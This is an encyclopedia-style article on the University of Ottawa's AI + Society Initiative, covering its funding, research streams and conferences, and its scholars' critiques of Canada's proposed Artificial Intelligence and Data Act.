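# The University of Ottawa's AI + Society Initiative

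## Origins, funding and research

The AI + Society Initiative is a research program at the University of Ottawa on the law, ethics and governance of artificial intelligence. The university and Scotiabank, one of Canada's largest banks, announced it on 28 January 2020. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor who works on technology and intellectual property, has directed it since then. Most of its scholars come from law and the social sciences. The Initiative supports student and postdoctoral fellows, holds conferences, and publishes policy briefs with IVADO, an AI research consortium led by Université de Montréal.

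The Initiative's research has four streams: inclusion, regulation, health and environment. They focus on law, discrimination and public policy, and none includes work on technical alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) or catastrophic risk. Most public information about the Initiative comes from the university, and much of it describes plans.

### A program inside a research centre

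The Initiative belongs to the Centre for Law, Technology and Society, a University of Ottawa research centre dating from 2009 that Martin-Bariteau also directs. According to the University of Ottawa's launch announcement, *AI + Society Initiative*, the Centre had more than 100 researchers and students. The announcement listed a founding team drawn largely from the Centre: Jane Bailey, Elizabeth Dubois, Michael Geist, Jason Millar, Amy Salyzyn, Teresa Scassa and Valerie Steeves. Karine Gentelet, a sociologist at the Université du Québec en Outaouais and an associate member of the Centre, joined them.

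The Initiative formally answers to others besides the Centre. The University of Ottawa calls it a "university strategic initiative" under the joint stewardship of two vice-presidents' offices, one for research and one for external relations. Much of the day-to-day work goes through Martin-Bariteau, who directs both the Initiative and the Centre, according to his profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where he is a faculty associate. He is also the University Research Chair in Technology and Society, and the chair shares an office and a contact address with the Initiative at the University of Ottawa. Outsiders will often find it hard to tell whether a report is the work of the Initiative, the Centre, or a professor who belongs to both.

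The Initiative is easy to confuse with several other AI projects at the university. The University of Ottawa lists it among a dozen current and recent projects of the Centre, including HALO, a health-AI project. The Centre developed HALO with the Faculty of Medicine and the Centre for Health Law, Policy and Ethics, according to Canadian Lawyer's *uOttawa's health AI and law initiative aims to back feds' AI healthcare*. Céline Castets-Renard, another Ottawa law professor, holds a research chair on accountable AI that is separate from the Initiative.

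### Who has paid for it

Scotiabank gave $750,000 to start the program. The money was to cover four years, according to 3BL Media's launch-week article *University of Ottawa AI Initiative Investigates Inclusion, Regulation*. The Ottawa Business Journal reported that two projects would split the money, one on inclusive design and one on regulation. The bank's release, which ran as Finextra's *Scotiabank gifts $750,000 to University of Ottawa to support AI research*, said the gift would pay for postdoctoral fellowships, international internships and student research fellowships, among other things.

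Scotiabank, which uses AI, was paying for research on how governments should regulate AI. Lora Paglia, the executive who spoke for the bank about the gift, was open about its interest. She told 3BL Media that the bank needed to plan for future skills and that industry had a chance to work with regulators on governance standards. The launch accounts do not mention the bank having any say over the research, or any rule against it having one.

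The launch plan was to create two postdoctoral fellowships, one in each stream, and to send students and professors to research centres in Israel, Brazil and Mexico. The University of Ottawa filled both fellowships. It lists Karni Chagal-Feferkorn as the fellow in regulation from 2020 to 2022, followed by Cristiano de Souza Therrien, and Rachana Devkota as the fellow in inclusion from 2020 to 2022. The list does not show who, if anyone, went abroad.

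In the summer of 2020, the initiative gained a second source of funding, the Alex Trebek Forum for Dialogue. The forum is a public-policy program at the university, funded by a gift from Alex Trebek, the alumnus who hosted the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. It funded a Project on AI for Healthy Humans and Environments, which became the health and environment streams. The university did not give the amount when it announced the project.

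The Scotiabank gift should have run out in early 2024, counting from January 2020, but the Scotiabank Fund appears in later work. A directory dated August 2024 acknowledges its support, and the university's list of people includes a Scotiabank Student Fellow for 2024 and several others listed as current. The university's descriptions of the Fund do not make clear whether the bank gave more money or the university spread the first gift over a longer period.

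The rest of the funding is largely public research money. The University of Ottawa names Scotiabank, the federal Canada Research Chairs Program, the university's own chairs program, and the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC), a federal funding agency, as funders of the regulation stream. The health stream has had support from the federal health research agency and from CIFAR, a Canadian research organization. The university does not say how much each funder contributed. The chairs programs support professors who would probably do much of this research without the Initiative, so it is hard to determine how much of that money to count as funding for the Initiative.

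### Regulation

Regulation is the broadest of the four streams, with six projects. Martin-Bariteau and Scassa, a specialist in information law, lead it, working with Salyzyn, Bailey and Geist. Across the projects, the researchers study whether existing Canadian law can deal with AI or has to change, and what Canada can learn from other countries. They expect different countries' rules to conflict, because AI crosses borders while most regulation is national and reflects local values.

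The project on automated decisions starts from two federal instruments. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets rules for federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions. The accompanying Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a structured review of a system's risks that a department completes before using the system. The researchers compare both with the principles of administrative law and natural justice, which entitle a person to a hearing and an unbiased decision-maker. They ask how well these principles apply to automated decisions, what would have to be adapted, and which gaps the principles cannot fill. Someone turned down by an official can ask for reasons and object to the official's prejudice, but when a statistical model has produced the result, it is much less clear what would count as a reason or whose prejudice is at issue.

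One line of copyright work concerns competitiveness, specifically whether Canadian law creates barriers to AI development that other countries' laws do not. A second concerns AI and creativity, and a third links copyright to discrimination. Developers who fear infringement claims may train systems on "low risk" data, such as works old enough to be out of copyright, and those systems can pick up the biases of a narrow or dated collection. On this view, easier access to protected material could make AI fairer. Geist discussed copyright and text mining with Faith Majekolagbe and Ruth Okediji at an April 2023 event that the Initiative held with the Berkman Klein Center.

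The data-sharing project also stems from an interest in access. Organizations already share data through channels such as open portals, paid interfaces, research infrastructure, and data trusts, in which a trustee manages data on behalf of others. Sharing is harder in all of these cases when the data contains personal information. A data holder can remove identifying details, restrict use through licence terms, or let researchers work only inside a secure site. The University of Ottawa acknowledges that each method has limits and that Canada may need new laws both to permit sharing and to protect privacy.

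The criminal justice project is the most sceptical in tone. Courts and parole authorities in some places have used software to automate parts of bail, sentencing and parole decisions, and studies have found that some of these tools discriminate against racialized communities, treating them more harshly. With similar tools under consideration in Canada, the researchers set out to build a framework for judging how the justice system could use them appropriately, "if at all". They also planned to look at human rights codes as a way to force more diversity and inclusion in AI systems.

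The last two projects in the stream are broader. One surveys Canadian law and policy on AI as a whole. The other goes beyond statutes to cover professional conduct rules, norms and technical standards, and maps ethical frameworks for machine learning, virtual assistants and blockchain. Martin-Bariteau and Scassa edited a 2021 book on the same subject as the survey, *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Canada*, for the legal publisher LexisNexis. Scassa also wrote an article on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a federal bill that lapsed in January 2025. The Initiative's work outside the six projects includes a report on the use of AI in Canadian politics, which it released jointly with another of the university's research chairs, according to the Centre for Law, Technology and Society.

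### Inclusion and the First Nations directory

Scholars in the inclusion stream study how to keep AI from deepening existing injustice, partly as an engineering problem. The University of Ottawa observes that industry groups have written plenty of ethical principles for AI, but few have shown how to turn a principle into a design requirement, build it into a system, and check that it works. Millar, an engineer and philosopher whose interests were close to this problem, planned at the launch to study the ethics of driverless cars. A second project was to produce lesson plans and videos on AI for young people and their teachers. In a third, researchers were building a database of literature on COVID-19 contact-tracing apps and designing impact assessments for them. Bailey, Steeves and three co-authors wrote a chapter on AI and technology-facilitated violence and abuse for the 2021 LexisNexis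 book.

The same Scotiabank money funded the directory for First Nations. The First Nations of Quebec and Labrador Health and Social Services Commission published it and added it to an existing toolbox on research with Indigenous communities. The directory is dated August 2024, and the University of Ottawa announced it on 14 January 2025. It is a 12-page reading list meant to help First Nations in Quebec write their own guidelines on digital and AI ethics, and it makes no recommendations of its own.

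*Digital and Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Gentelet, Zumstein and colleagues, 2024) sorts its references into two parts, one for principles and one for policies and tools that put them into practice. Each part separates international from Canadian sources, and sources for the general population from those about Indigenous peoples. The principles include the First Nations standards known as OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession of data) and the national Inuit strategy on research. The references also include a 2022 article by John Borrows and Lisa Austin, who objected that the federal bill containing AIDA ignored Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about themselves.

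The section on principles fills most of the document, while the section on tools has about a dozen entries. Only one of those entries is a Canadian source on Indigenous peoples, a 2014 research protocol from the Assembly of First Nations Quebec-Labrador. The compilers call the directory non-exhaustive, so this is weak evidence about the field. Still, a community looking for a ready-made Canadian procedure for judging an AI system would find little in it.

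The Initiative supplied money and student labour for the directory, a publication of the First Nations of Quebec and Labrador Health and Social Services Commission. The University of Ottawa's *A new section on AI and digital in the Toolbox of Research* presents the directory as the work of Gentelet and Ottawa students, with support from the Scotiabank Fund. Three law students, Samantha Lee Hills, Jordan Spears and Tara Rose McDonald, worked on it as Scotiabank Student Fellows. The directory itself, however, has ten compilers, four of them on the Commission's staff. In its own notice, *Update of the Toolbox of research principles in an Aboriginal context*, the Commission confirms the Initiative's support and thanks Gentelet's students.

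### Health and environment

The health stream deals with rules on patient safety and privacy that legislators wrote for a kind of medicine AI may displace. Colleen Flood, Martin-Bariteau and Vanessa Gruben lead the work, which the University of Ottawa says focuses on regulating medical devices. The aim is to help regulators bring useful AI into health care quickly while keeping control of quality, safety and privacy. The stream is tied to "Machine M.D.", a project with its own federal health research grant, so the stream's output is hard to attribute to the Trebek money alone. Flood and Catherine Régis, a Université de Montréal law professor, contributed a chapter on health law to the 2021 book.

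Kelly Bronson, a social scientist who holds a Canada Research Chair in Science and Society, leads the environment stream, where she studies food production. Farmers can use machine learning to apply water, fertilizer and other inputs more precisely, which could reduce agriculture's environmental damage. The University of Ottawa describes this benefit as largely untested and points to possible social harms, such as robots displacing temporary foreign workers who are already vulnerable. The researchers want to know what policy could secure the environmental gains while sharing the risks fairly. Bronson's book *The Immaculate Conception of Data*, on agribusiness, activists and farm data, covers many of these issues. The Initiative and the Centre announced it together at the University of Ottawa.

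### The "made-in-Canada" white paper

In October 2025 Bronson and Anne Pasek, who studies media and the environment at Trent University, published a white paper that reaches well beyond farming. *Challenges and Opportunities for a Made-In-Canada Approach to Artificial Intelligence* has 13 authors, three of them from the University of Ottawa. They took the seven priorities that Prime Minister Mark Carney had set for his cabinet that May, from housing costs to relations with the United States, and worked out how AI bears on each. The University of Ottawa lists four main recommendations:

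- a Crown corporation (a company the government owns) to run a public cloud;
- regulation of AI in the housing and labour markets;
- priority for data-centre corridors that run on renewable energy;
- bright-line rules, meaning flat prohibitions or limits, for algorithms in policing and defence.

In Policy Options (2025), Pasek, Bronson and Jiaqi Wen argue that Canada cannot outspend American companies in a contest to build the largest general-purpose models, so it should stop trying and aim for a "green and ethical niche" of small models trained on good data for particular tasks. Such models need less electricity, so clean power can run more of them, and they depend less on the newest American chips and on American cloud companies. Relying less on those companies matters because American law can give the US government access to data on American-owned systems, even when the machines are in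 Canada. A public computing company would give Canadian firms and agencies an alternative, and local and Indigenous communities would help govern the new data-centre parks.

The argument about sovereignty is the stronger half of the case. The other half relies on the claim that general-purpose models keep failing to automate skilled work, which has become less convincing as the models have improved. If large models do many specialized jobs better than small ones, a Canadian niche will need buyers who care enough about privacy, energy use or independence from the United States to accept a weaker product. The authors think there could be a growing market of that kind, but they do not estimate its size.

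The article also shows that scholars connected with the Initiative differ in emphasis. Pasek, Bronson and Wen write that nobody should profit from models trained on "stolen data". Researchers in the regulation stream worry that tight copyright rules push developers toward narrow and biased data. The two concerns can be reconciled, for instance through licensing, but they favour different legislation.

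The Initiative contributed to the white paper indirectly by hosting the Trebek project, which supported years of the research behind the paper. An SSHRC grant called "Extractive AI" supported the paper itself. The 13 authors made the recommendations, and the university does not present them as the Initiative's position.

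## What its scholars said about Canada's proposed AI law

In June 2022 the federal government introduced Bill C-27, a package of three proposed statutes. Two dealt with privacy and revived a bill that had died before the 2021 election. The third, the new Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), would have set rules for companies that build, sell or run AI systems across Canada. Martin-Bariteau, Scassa and Geist all criticized how the government went about it. They did so under their own names, though in *Regulating AI in Canada*, Scassa (2023) thanks the Initiative for its support.

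### What the bill required

AIDA placed its main duties on "high-impact" systems without defining the term. *Bill C-27*, a Library of Parliament summary by Charland, Savoie and van den Berg (2022), explains that a system would count as high-impact if it met criteria set by regulation. No such regulation existed yet.

The proposed law did define two other terms. "Harm" meant physical or psychological harm, property damage, or economic loss suffered by an individual. "Biased output" meant a decision, prediction or other output that treats someone worse, without justification, on a ground prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race or sex.

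The minister of industry would enforce the duties and could order a company to hand over records, pay for an audit, or stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. A company convicted of breaching its duties could be fined up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. For separate crimes, such as recklessly releasing a system that then caused serious harm, the maximum fine rose to $25 million or 5%, and individuals could go to prison.

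Under clauses 36 and 37, the Governor in Council (the federal cabinet acting formally) would write most of the missing rules as regulations, which don't need a new vote in Parliament. Cabinet would decide what made a system high-impact, what measures companies had to take against risk, and when harm was "material". The minister alone would make a narrower set of rules on records, public descriptions and notices of harm.

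### How it would have applied to a hiring tool

Suppose a company in Ottawa sells software that ranks job applicants, and employers in several provinces buy it. The company trades across provincial borders, so AIDA would apply. Its lawyers, reading the bill in 2022, could have told it this much:

| Clause | What the bill required of the company | What depended on regulations |
|---|---|---|
| 7: assess | Decide whether the tool is high-impact | The criteria and the method of assessment (cabinet) |
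| 8: mitigate | Set up measures to identify, assess and reduce risks of harm or biased output | What the measures had to include (cabinet) |
| 9: monitor | Check that staff follow the measures and that they work | How to check (cabinet) |
| 10: keep records | Describe the measures in general terms and give reasons for the clause 7 assessment | What the records had to contain (minister) |
| 11: publish | Post a plain-language account of the tool's intended use, its outputs and the measures against risk | When and how to publish, and any further content (minister) |
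| 12: give notice | Tell the minister as soon as feasible if the tool causes, or is likely to cause, material harm | What counts as material (cabinet) and the form of the notice (minister) |

The company could reasonably have guessed the first answer. In 2023 the Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, a policy paper explaining the bill, listed job-screening tools among the systems of interest to the government. It mentioned a multinational whose résumé screener had discriminated against women. If the Ottawa company found that its own tool ranked women below men with similar experience, clause 8 plainly called for some response. But the regulations would determine how large a gap the company could leave and how often it had to test for one.

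An employer using the tool would also have duties, including publishing its own description of how it used the system. But Scassa points out that AIDA gave individuals, such as a rejected applicant, no way to file a complaint. They could still use human rights law, but the Government of Canada observed that people subject to AI bias may never find out about it.

The company was unlikely to face a fine before the regulations were written, because Cabinet would choose when AIDA came into force and the government planned to make the first regulations by then. The more immediate problem was that members of Parliament would have to vote on the law without knowing which systems it covered.

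### The minister's conflicting roles

Martin-Bariteau criticized the bill in *AI Regulation Should Not Be a Blank Cheque for Government*, a 2023 article for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. He and his co-author, Maroussia Lévesque, an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argue that the bill gave the executive far too much power. Its undefined terms hinted at obligations that the government would fill in later, with little democratic oversight and little legal certainty in the meantime. They warn that the minister would write the rules and also be "the de facto judge, jury and executioner".

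They thought this should worry businesses, which need a regulator that does not change course with each government, and the public, which needs one with enough money, expertise and independence to supervise the industry.

The "judge and jury" phrase goes somewhat too far. Cabinet, not the minister alone, would write the most important rules, although the minister sits in cabinet and would normally propose them. The Government of Canada stressed that the minister could only refer a case to the Public Prosecution Service, which would decide whether to prosecute, and a court would then have to convict. The criticism is fairer for measures that did not begin in court. The minister could order audits, corrections and shutdowns, and the bill also allowed administrative penalties, which are fines without a criminal trial. Scassa notes that the bill did not settle who would impose those penalties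 or hear appeals.

Scassa's own objection concerns the minister's department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), whose job includes promoting the Canadian AI industry. The bill allowed the minister to delegate enforcement to an AI and Data Commissioner, but the commissioner would be a senior official in the same department without security of tenure. An advisory committee could offer outside views, but the bill set no rules for its membership and let the minister decide whether to publish its advice.

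The government responded that enforcement decisions shape policy in a new field, so the same people should handle both in the early years. A senior official made a similar case to The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, pointing out that the commissioners of competition and patents are also linked to ISED (Hemmadi, 2023, *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work*). The comparison shows that a regulator can have close ties to a department, but it is weaker evidence that this one would have been independent. According to Scassa, other federal commissioners have their own agencies and statutory powers, while this one would have had only the powers that the minister chose to delegate.

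### Whether the bill was "agile"

The preamble to Bill C-27 promised an "agile" regulatory framework, and much of Scassa's article is about that word. The term comes from software development, where a 2001 manifesto favoured responding to change over following a plan. Policy writers later borrowed it for regulation that can keep up with technology. Scassa draws on a World Economic Forum report that describes agile regulation as a cycle in which a regulator tries something, measures the result, learns from it and adjusts.

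A cycle like that needs a regulator to run it. Financial and privacy regulators, for example, have set up "sandboxes", where companies test new products under supervision and the regulator learns what rules would work. AIDA created no independent body and gave no existing one the job. Scassa called the bill "almost a regulatory blank cheque" because she thought it simply moved the power to set legal norms from Parliament to the executive.

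She added that the regulations might never arrive. Parliament passed an anti-spam law in 2010 that gave individuals a right to sue, and twelve years later that right still had no regulations. She also expected the government to fill some of the gaps in AIDA with technical standards, and she doubted that civil society was really represented in the groups that wrote them. One of the main Canadian standards groups consisted mostly of large companies.

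The government said regulations would let it be precise, match the rules of trading partners and update the law as the technology changed. This case is stronger than Scassa allows in her article. She later told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (*Evidence*, 2026) that generative AI reached the public in November 2022, five months after the government introduced the bill, and that the bill was not ready for it. If Parliament had fixed a list of high-impact systems in June 2022, the list would soon have been out of date. But the government's own process was also slow, with a timetable of two years: six months to consult, twelve to draft the regulations, three to consult again and three to bring them into force.

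### Gaps in coverage

Scassa agrees that AI suits risk regulation, which tries to prevent harm instead of compensating people afterward. Lawsuits over AI are expensive, and it can be hard to prove that a system caused a particular loss. But she argues that AIDA defined the risks too narrowly, as harm to individuals, mostly of kinds that can be measured. If a hiring tool screens out a racialized group, each applicant may lose a job, but the group also loses income and trust, and the bias may show up only in aggregate data. The federal directive on automated decisions already covered effects on communities and ecosystems. The government replied that AIDA did protect groups, because companies would have to look for bias before it spread. This answers the objection only for bias on the grounds listed in human rights law.

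Some of the gaps came from the constitution. The federal government can regulate trade between provinces and with other countries, but business within a single province is mainly a provincial matter. AIDA therefore covered only AI systems in interprovincial or international trade. It would probably not apply to a company that built a hiring tool and sold it only within Manitoba. Canada's existing private-sector privacy law does cover commercial activity inside a province, unless the province has a similar law of its own, but AIDA had no equivalent provision. A Quebec company that sold across borders, however, might have to follow both federal and Quebec rules on anonymizing data.

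Other gaps in the bill were deliberate. AIDA did not apply to federal institutions, so it would not have covered systems that the government built for itself, though a private supplier could still have duties. (The Initiative's 2026 policy brief is about government use of AI.) The bill also excluded any product or service under the control of the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies. Scassa thought this exclusion was much too broad because it covered ordinary office uses as well as military ones. In 2020, for example, the Department of National Defence had contracted for an AI tool to help with hiring. The European Union's proposed AI law, by contrast, exempted only systems for exclusively military purposes.

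### Start again or amend

Scassa concluded that Canada should scrap AIDA and hold a proper consultation. In the meantime, she suggested, the government could work with the provinces on common standards and give more money and power to existing regulators, including the privacy, competition and human rights commissioners. It could also create an independent agency to run a scheme like AIDA's. She pointed to the 2000 privacy law as a better model because it grew out of a code that business, consumer groups and others had negotiated.

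Geist made the same complaint about process in testimony to the House of Commons industry committee, published on openparliament.ca. He called racing ahead without consultation "just the wrong way" to regulate something every Canadian has an interest in. He said the government had done the same with its guardrails for generative AI, working them out privately over a summer and releasing them with almost no public discussion.

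The government promised that after the bill passed, it would consult on questions including which systems should count as high-impact, then publish draft regulations and take comments for 60 days. The minister also told the committee that officials had held more than 300 meetings on Bill C-27 after introducing it. These were real opportunities to be heard, but they came after the government had chosen the basic design, which Scassa most wanted to reopen.

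Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal researcher who helped develop deep learning, was a prominent supporter of the bill. In testimony on openparliament.ca, even a parliamentary committee witness who wanted to split AIDA from the rest of Bill C-27 described him as one of its champions. The same witness cited Scassa's research as proof that the bill lacked substance. Bengio testified in February 2024 alongside Catherine Régis, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2024).

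### The November 2023 amendments

By late 2023 the government had accepted part of the criticism. François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, sent the committee a long set of amendments, and the accompanying guide from ISED (2023) acknowledged complaints about unclear terms and about the minister's powers. The amendments replaced the missing definition with seven classes of high-impact use:

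- employment decisions, including hiring, pay, promotion and termination;
- decisions about whether a person gets a service, at what cost and in what order;
- biometric identification without consent, and biometric assessment of behaviour or state of mind;
- moderation and ranking of online content;
- health care and emergency services, except medical devices;
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies;
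- policing.

Cabinet could add or remove classes by regulation, but it would first have to consider the severity of possible harm, the effects on human rights and society, and whether another law already covered the risk. New duties would apply to general-purpose systems, which people can use for many tasks. The commissioner would gain the power to enter premises, test systems and carry out audits, and would have to publish an annual report. The minister would keep the power to order companies to fix problems, and the commissioner would remain within ISED.

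The company with the hiring tool would now know the answer to the first question, because its product clearly fell into the first class. It would have to assess reasonably foreseeable uses as well as intended ones, and make human oversight possible. Employers using the tool would need a way to receive feedback on its performance. Regulations would still supply much of the detail.

Scassa commented when the minister had outlined the amendments but their full text was not yet available. She told Hemmadi that they left "the overall structure and approach baked into the legislation". Champagne had said that Canada could be the first country with a framework for AI, and she replied that there was "no prize" for that. She preferred a broad national conversation. After the text came out, the Canadian law firm Osler called the amendments a wholesale change to the original framework in *Key features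 and implications of ISED's sweeping amendments*, its announcement of a panel on which Scassa spoke. Both judgments can be right. The amendments rewrote most of the duties but kept the regulator inside the department, and they could not make up for the lack of consultation before the bill.

Scassa criticized the seven classes in 2026, telling the committee that they mainly covered uses of AI on people, although systems in factories and other industrial settings can also carry serious risks. She acknowledged that Cabinet could have added such systems later.

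### After the bill lapsed

AIDA lapsed in January 2025, when the government prorogued Parliament, ending the session and its unfinished bills. According to Stevenson and da Mota, in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, the bill had spent nearly three years in Parliament without producing one enforceable rule. It was never voted down, so its end is hard to attribute to its critics. Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, argue that the bill's shortcomings delayed it until it lapsed. Scassa similarly thinks the lack of early consultation led to misconceptions that made the bill hard to advance. Neither account shows that her article, or Martin-Bariteau's, changed the outcome. It is unclear whether the articles led to the amendments, since businesses and many others had also asked for clearer terms.

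Champagne had warned in 2023 that without AIDA, AI systems would remain unregulated in Canada for many more years. On 9 March 2026, Scassa told the committee that Canada did have AI regulation, although 92% of Canadians surveyed by the accounting firm KPMG believed it had none. She said privacy law already applies to many uses of AI, and human rights commissions, financial regulators and law societies have issued their own guidance. Federal departments follow the directive on automated decisions, and the government had begun a public register of the AI systems it uses.

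She saw gaps in this patchwork, though. Much of it is voluntary, and nobody checks whether organizations comply. It is also so scattered that small businesses struggle to follow it and the public hardly knows it exists. She proposed a national body to coordinate the rules, work with the provinces and hear people's concerns about AI systems. She thought AIDA was not coming back. She expected a new privacy bill that would probably deal with automated decisions by companies, and possibly a law on online harms.

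Her position on consultation had also shifted with the circumstances. In 2023 she wanted the government to drop its bill and start again. In 2026 a committee member said she had rightly criticized the consultations on the government's new AI strategy as rushed, and asked whether the government should restart them. She said the strategy should go ahead because the matter was urgent, as long as the government kept talking to the public afterward.

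The government released the strategy, "AI for All", in June 2026. Stevenson and da Mota responded, much like Scassa, that Canada should now put coordinating its existing rules ahead of writing new ones. An analysis at Just Security, an American law and policy site, instead examined whether law constrains a government's power over AI. Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau had raised much the same concern about AIDA three years earlier.

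## Conferences and programs for students and new scholars

In October 2023, while Parliament was studying Bill C-27, the Initiative held an international conference in Ottawa called "Shaping AI for Just Futures". It offered early-career researchers a workshop, a poster session and travel funding, and later published some of their work in a blog series.

### The 2023 conference

Kate Crawford, a scholar known for her work on the labour, energy and raw materials behind AI, gave a free public lecture on 18 October. Two days of panels followed. The University of Ottawa's *Shaping AI for Just Futures* lists sessions across all four of the Initiative's research streams, on copyright, privacy, equality, medical devices and the environment, as well as sessions on migration and online abuse. Millar and Chantal Rodier led a session on using metaphors and comics to design ethical AI. Latanya Sweeney,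 a Harvard computer scientist who showed how easily people can be identified in supposedly anonymous data, gave the closing talk. Regular tickets cost $40 for students and up to $125 for others, and the university later posted recordings on YouTube.

Martin-Bariteau chaired the opening panel, on regulation around the world. According to *Shaping AI for just futures*, a University of Ottawa article about the panel, the speakers had "divergent visions driven by local circumstances". The article reports no direct argument between them, but they clearly differed on how specific a law should be. Sergio Branco, of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, said the industry moves so fast that detailed laws soon become obsolete. He favoured broad principles and consensus-building. The Canadian government had defended AIDA in similar terms, except that AIDA left the details to cabinet.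 Célia Zolynski of Université Panthéon-Sorbonne described the European Union's more structured approach, which sorts AI systems by risk and sets duties for each category.

The speakers also described different levels of government taking the lead. Woodrow Hartzog of Boston University said American rules were emerging from the bottom up, through city bans on government use of facial recognition and state bills on narrow problems such as robots with mounted weapons. Caroline Ncube of the University of Cape Town said the African Union was backing a continental working group and a blueprint for national strategies. Many African states use AI that others have built. She wanted transparent government, partly to prevent regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator.

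Nagla Rizk, an economist at the American University in Cairo, was concerned with who gains from AI. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were spending heavily to become world leaders by 2031, while Tunisia was concentrating on small businesses and representative data. Rizk supported the focus on small businesses and worried about a return to the "trickle-down" policies that had favoured large companies before the Arab Spring. Marcelo Thompson of the University of Hong Kong said it was "virtually impossible" to regulate technology without imposing political values. If so, a country that copies another's AI law also adopts some of its values. The article ends with the question of whether countries will keep their own approaches or follow the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to become world standards.

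Microsoft presented the conference and CIFAR sponsored it. The Scotiabank Fund, the Alex Trebek Forum, a sponsor listed only as X, and several university offices also supported it. The money from Microsoft and X came from their sponsorship of We Robot 2020, a conference that moved online because of the pandemic. The university does not identify X, and an earlier French version of its *Shaping AI for Just Futures* page has "X Intel" in the same place.

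The organizers stated that sponsors had no input into the organization, the schedule or the choice of speakers. The timing supports this for Microsoft and X, which had originally paid for a different event three years earlier. The organizers' statement is the only evidence for the other sponsors, though it is a clearer assurance than anything in the launch accounts of the Scotiabank gift.

### The workshop for emerging scholars

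The Initiative scheduled a one-day workshop on AI regulation for 18 October, just before the panels. Master's and doctoral students in law or a related area of public policy could apply, as could postdoctoral fellows and lecturers or professors without a permanent or tenure-track job. The University of Ottawa set out the process in its call for submissions:

1. By 16 July, applicants sent an abstract in English of up to 2,500 characters, or about 400 words. The paper had to take a comparative or global view of AI regulation and be unpublished, although authors could share drafts on networks such as SSRN.
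2. A committee led by Martin-Bariteau and Scassa reviewed the abstracts double-blind, meaning that reviewers and applicants did not know each other's identities.
3. Successful applicants had until 15 September to submit a full paper of up to 7,000 words, including footnotes.
4. At the workshop, at least one experienced reviewer and the other participants would comment on each paper, so that the author could revise it before sending it to a journal.
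5. The best paper would win C$1,500, which co-authors would split equally.

One author of each accepted paper could attend the conference free and apply for travel and accommodation funding. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a federal agency that funds research in developing countries, offered this funding to scholars from low- and middle-income countries, and the Scotiabank Fund was to help other authors. Applicants had to request funding when they submitted their abstracts, but the committee promised to judge submissions on merit alone.

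The university's accounts of the 2023 conference do not name a winner. Martin-Bariteau and Chagal-Feferkorn, then the Initiative's postdoctoral fellow in regulation, hosted the first workshop online over two days in 2021, with eight papers. The University of Ottawa announced that Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino had won the $1,500 award and that Aileen Nielsen of ETH Zurich had won $500 as runner-up. Fraser and Bello y Villarino were both fellows at an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. The centre's December 2021 article, *ADM+S research fellows receive international AI + Regulation Emerging Scholar Award* (Nickels, 2021), calls the prize the 2022 award, so some accounts may date it a year late.

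Fraser and Bello y Villarino wrote that the EU's proposed AI law would require companies to reduce the risks of high-risk systems until the remaining risk was acceptable, but did not explain how to decide what was acceptable. They argued for weighing the costs of a precaution against its benefits, and looked for workable tests in European rules on medical devices and in the law of negligence and workplace safety in common-law countries. Canadian companies would have faced a similar problem under AIDA.

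Nielsen's paper was about algorithms that are too accurate. A program that infers illness from a person's shopping records, for example, could do more harm as it becomes more accurate. She proposed "accuracy bounding", a limit on how well an algorithm may perform, to work alongside fairness audits and security rules.

After the first workshop, the Initiative said it would hold another in Europe in fall 2022. That workshop apparently did not take place, since *Opportunities for emerging scholars in AI and society* (Martin-Bariteau, 2023) calls the 2023 workshop the second. The university now describes the series as biennial, so the next would have been due in 2025. The Initiative's *News* page, with items from May 2024 to October 2025, has no call for papers or award for 2025. The page carries only selected news and may have omitted a small workshop, but there is no evidence that one took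 place.

### The blog series

The Initiative publishes short articles by newer researchers in a series called Global Emerging Voices in AI and Society. Many grew out of the workshops and the 2023 poster session. By August 2025 the series had twelve articles, eight in English and four in French, on subjects including deepfake pornography, software for landlords, election disinformation and social benefits in Quebec.

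An international committee chose the workshop papers and posters, but that selection was not a review of the posts. The University of Ottawa's *Global Emerging Voices in AI and Society* carries a warning that the Initiative's professors do not supervise the posts and that the posts have not been peer reviewed. The authors are responsible for any opinions or mistakes. The two posts discussed below carry only a shorter notice about opinions and errors, so a reader who arrives from a search engine could miss the warning.

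In *Addressing gender bias in AI*, Seval and Gadoni Canaan examine the federal Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that scores the risk of an automated system. They argue that departments often complete such assessments only once, during development, although a system can change after it goes into use. They want repeated assessments and use of the "woman question", a method from feminist legal theory of asking how an apparently neutral rule or technology might harm or exclude women. In practice, this would involve more varied design teams and more representative training data.

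Repeated checks are justified even for a system that does not learn after release, because the people it is used on may change. But the post's examples (facial recognition, job-search engines and an American algorithm for predicting hospital readmissions) show only that bias occurs, not that the Canadian questionnaire has missed a gender bias. In the hospital case, according to the post, an impact assessment helped correct the bias. The authors planned a longer version for a 2025 book, which would have more room for Canadian evidence.

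In the other post, *The “Brussels Effect” and beyond*, Costa dos Anjos addresses the question that closed the regulation panel. The post is a version of his paper for the 2023 workshop. He explains that the EU's market is large enough for its rules to spread abroad, as its 2018 data protection law did. Many governments now treat the EU's AI Act as a template. Costa dos Anjos, a Brazilian legal scholar then at Sciences Po in Paris, thinks copying it would be a mistake for many countries in the Global South, which mostly import AI and have less money for research. He wants each country to fit its law to its own infrastructure, economic priorities and control over data.

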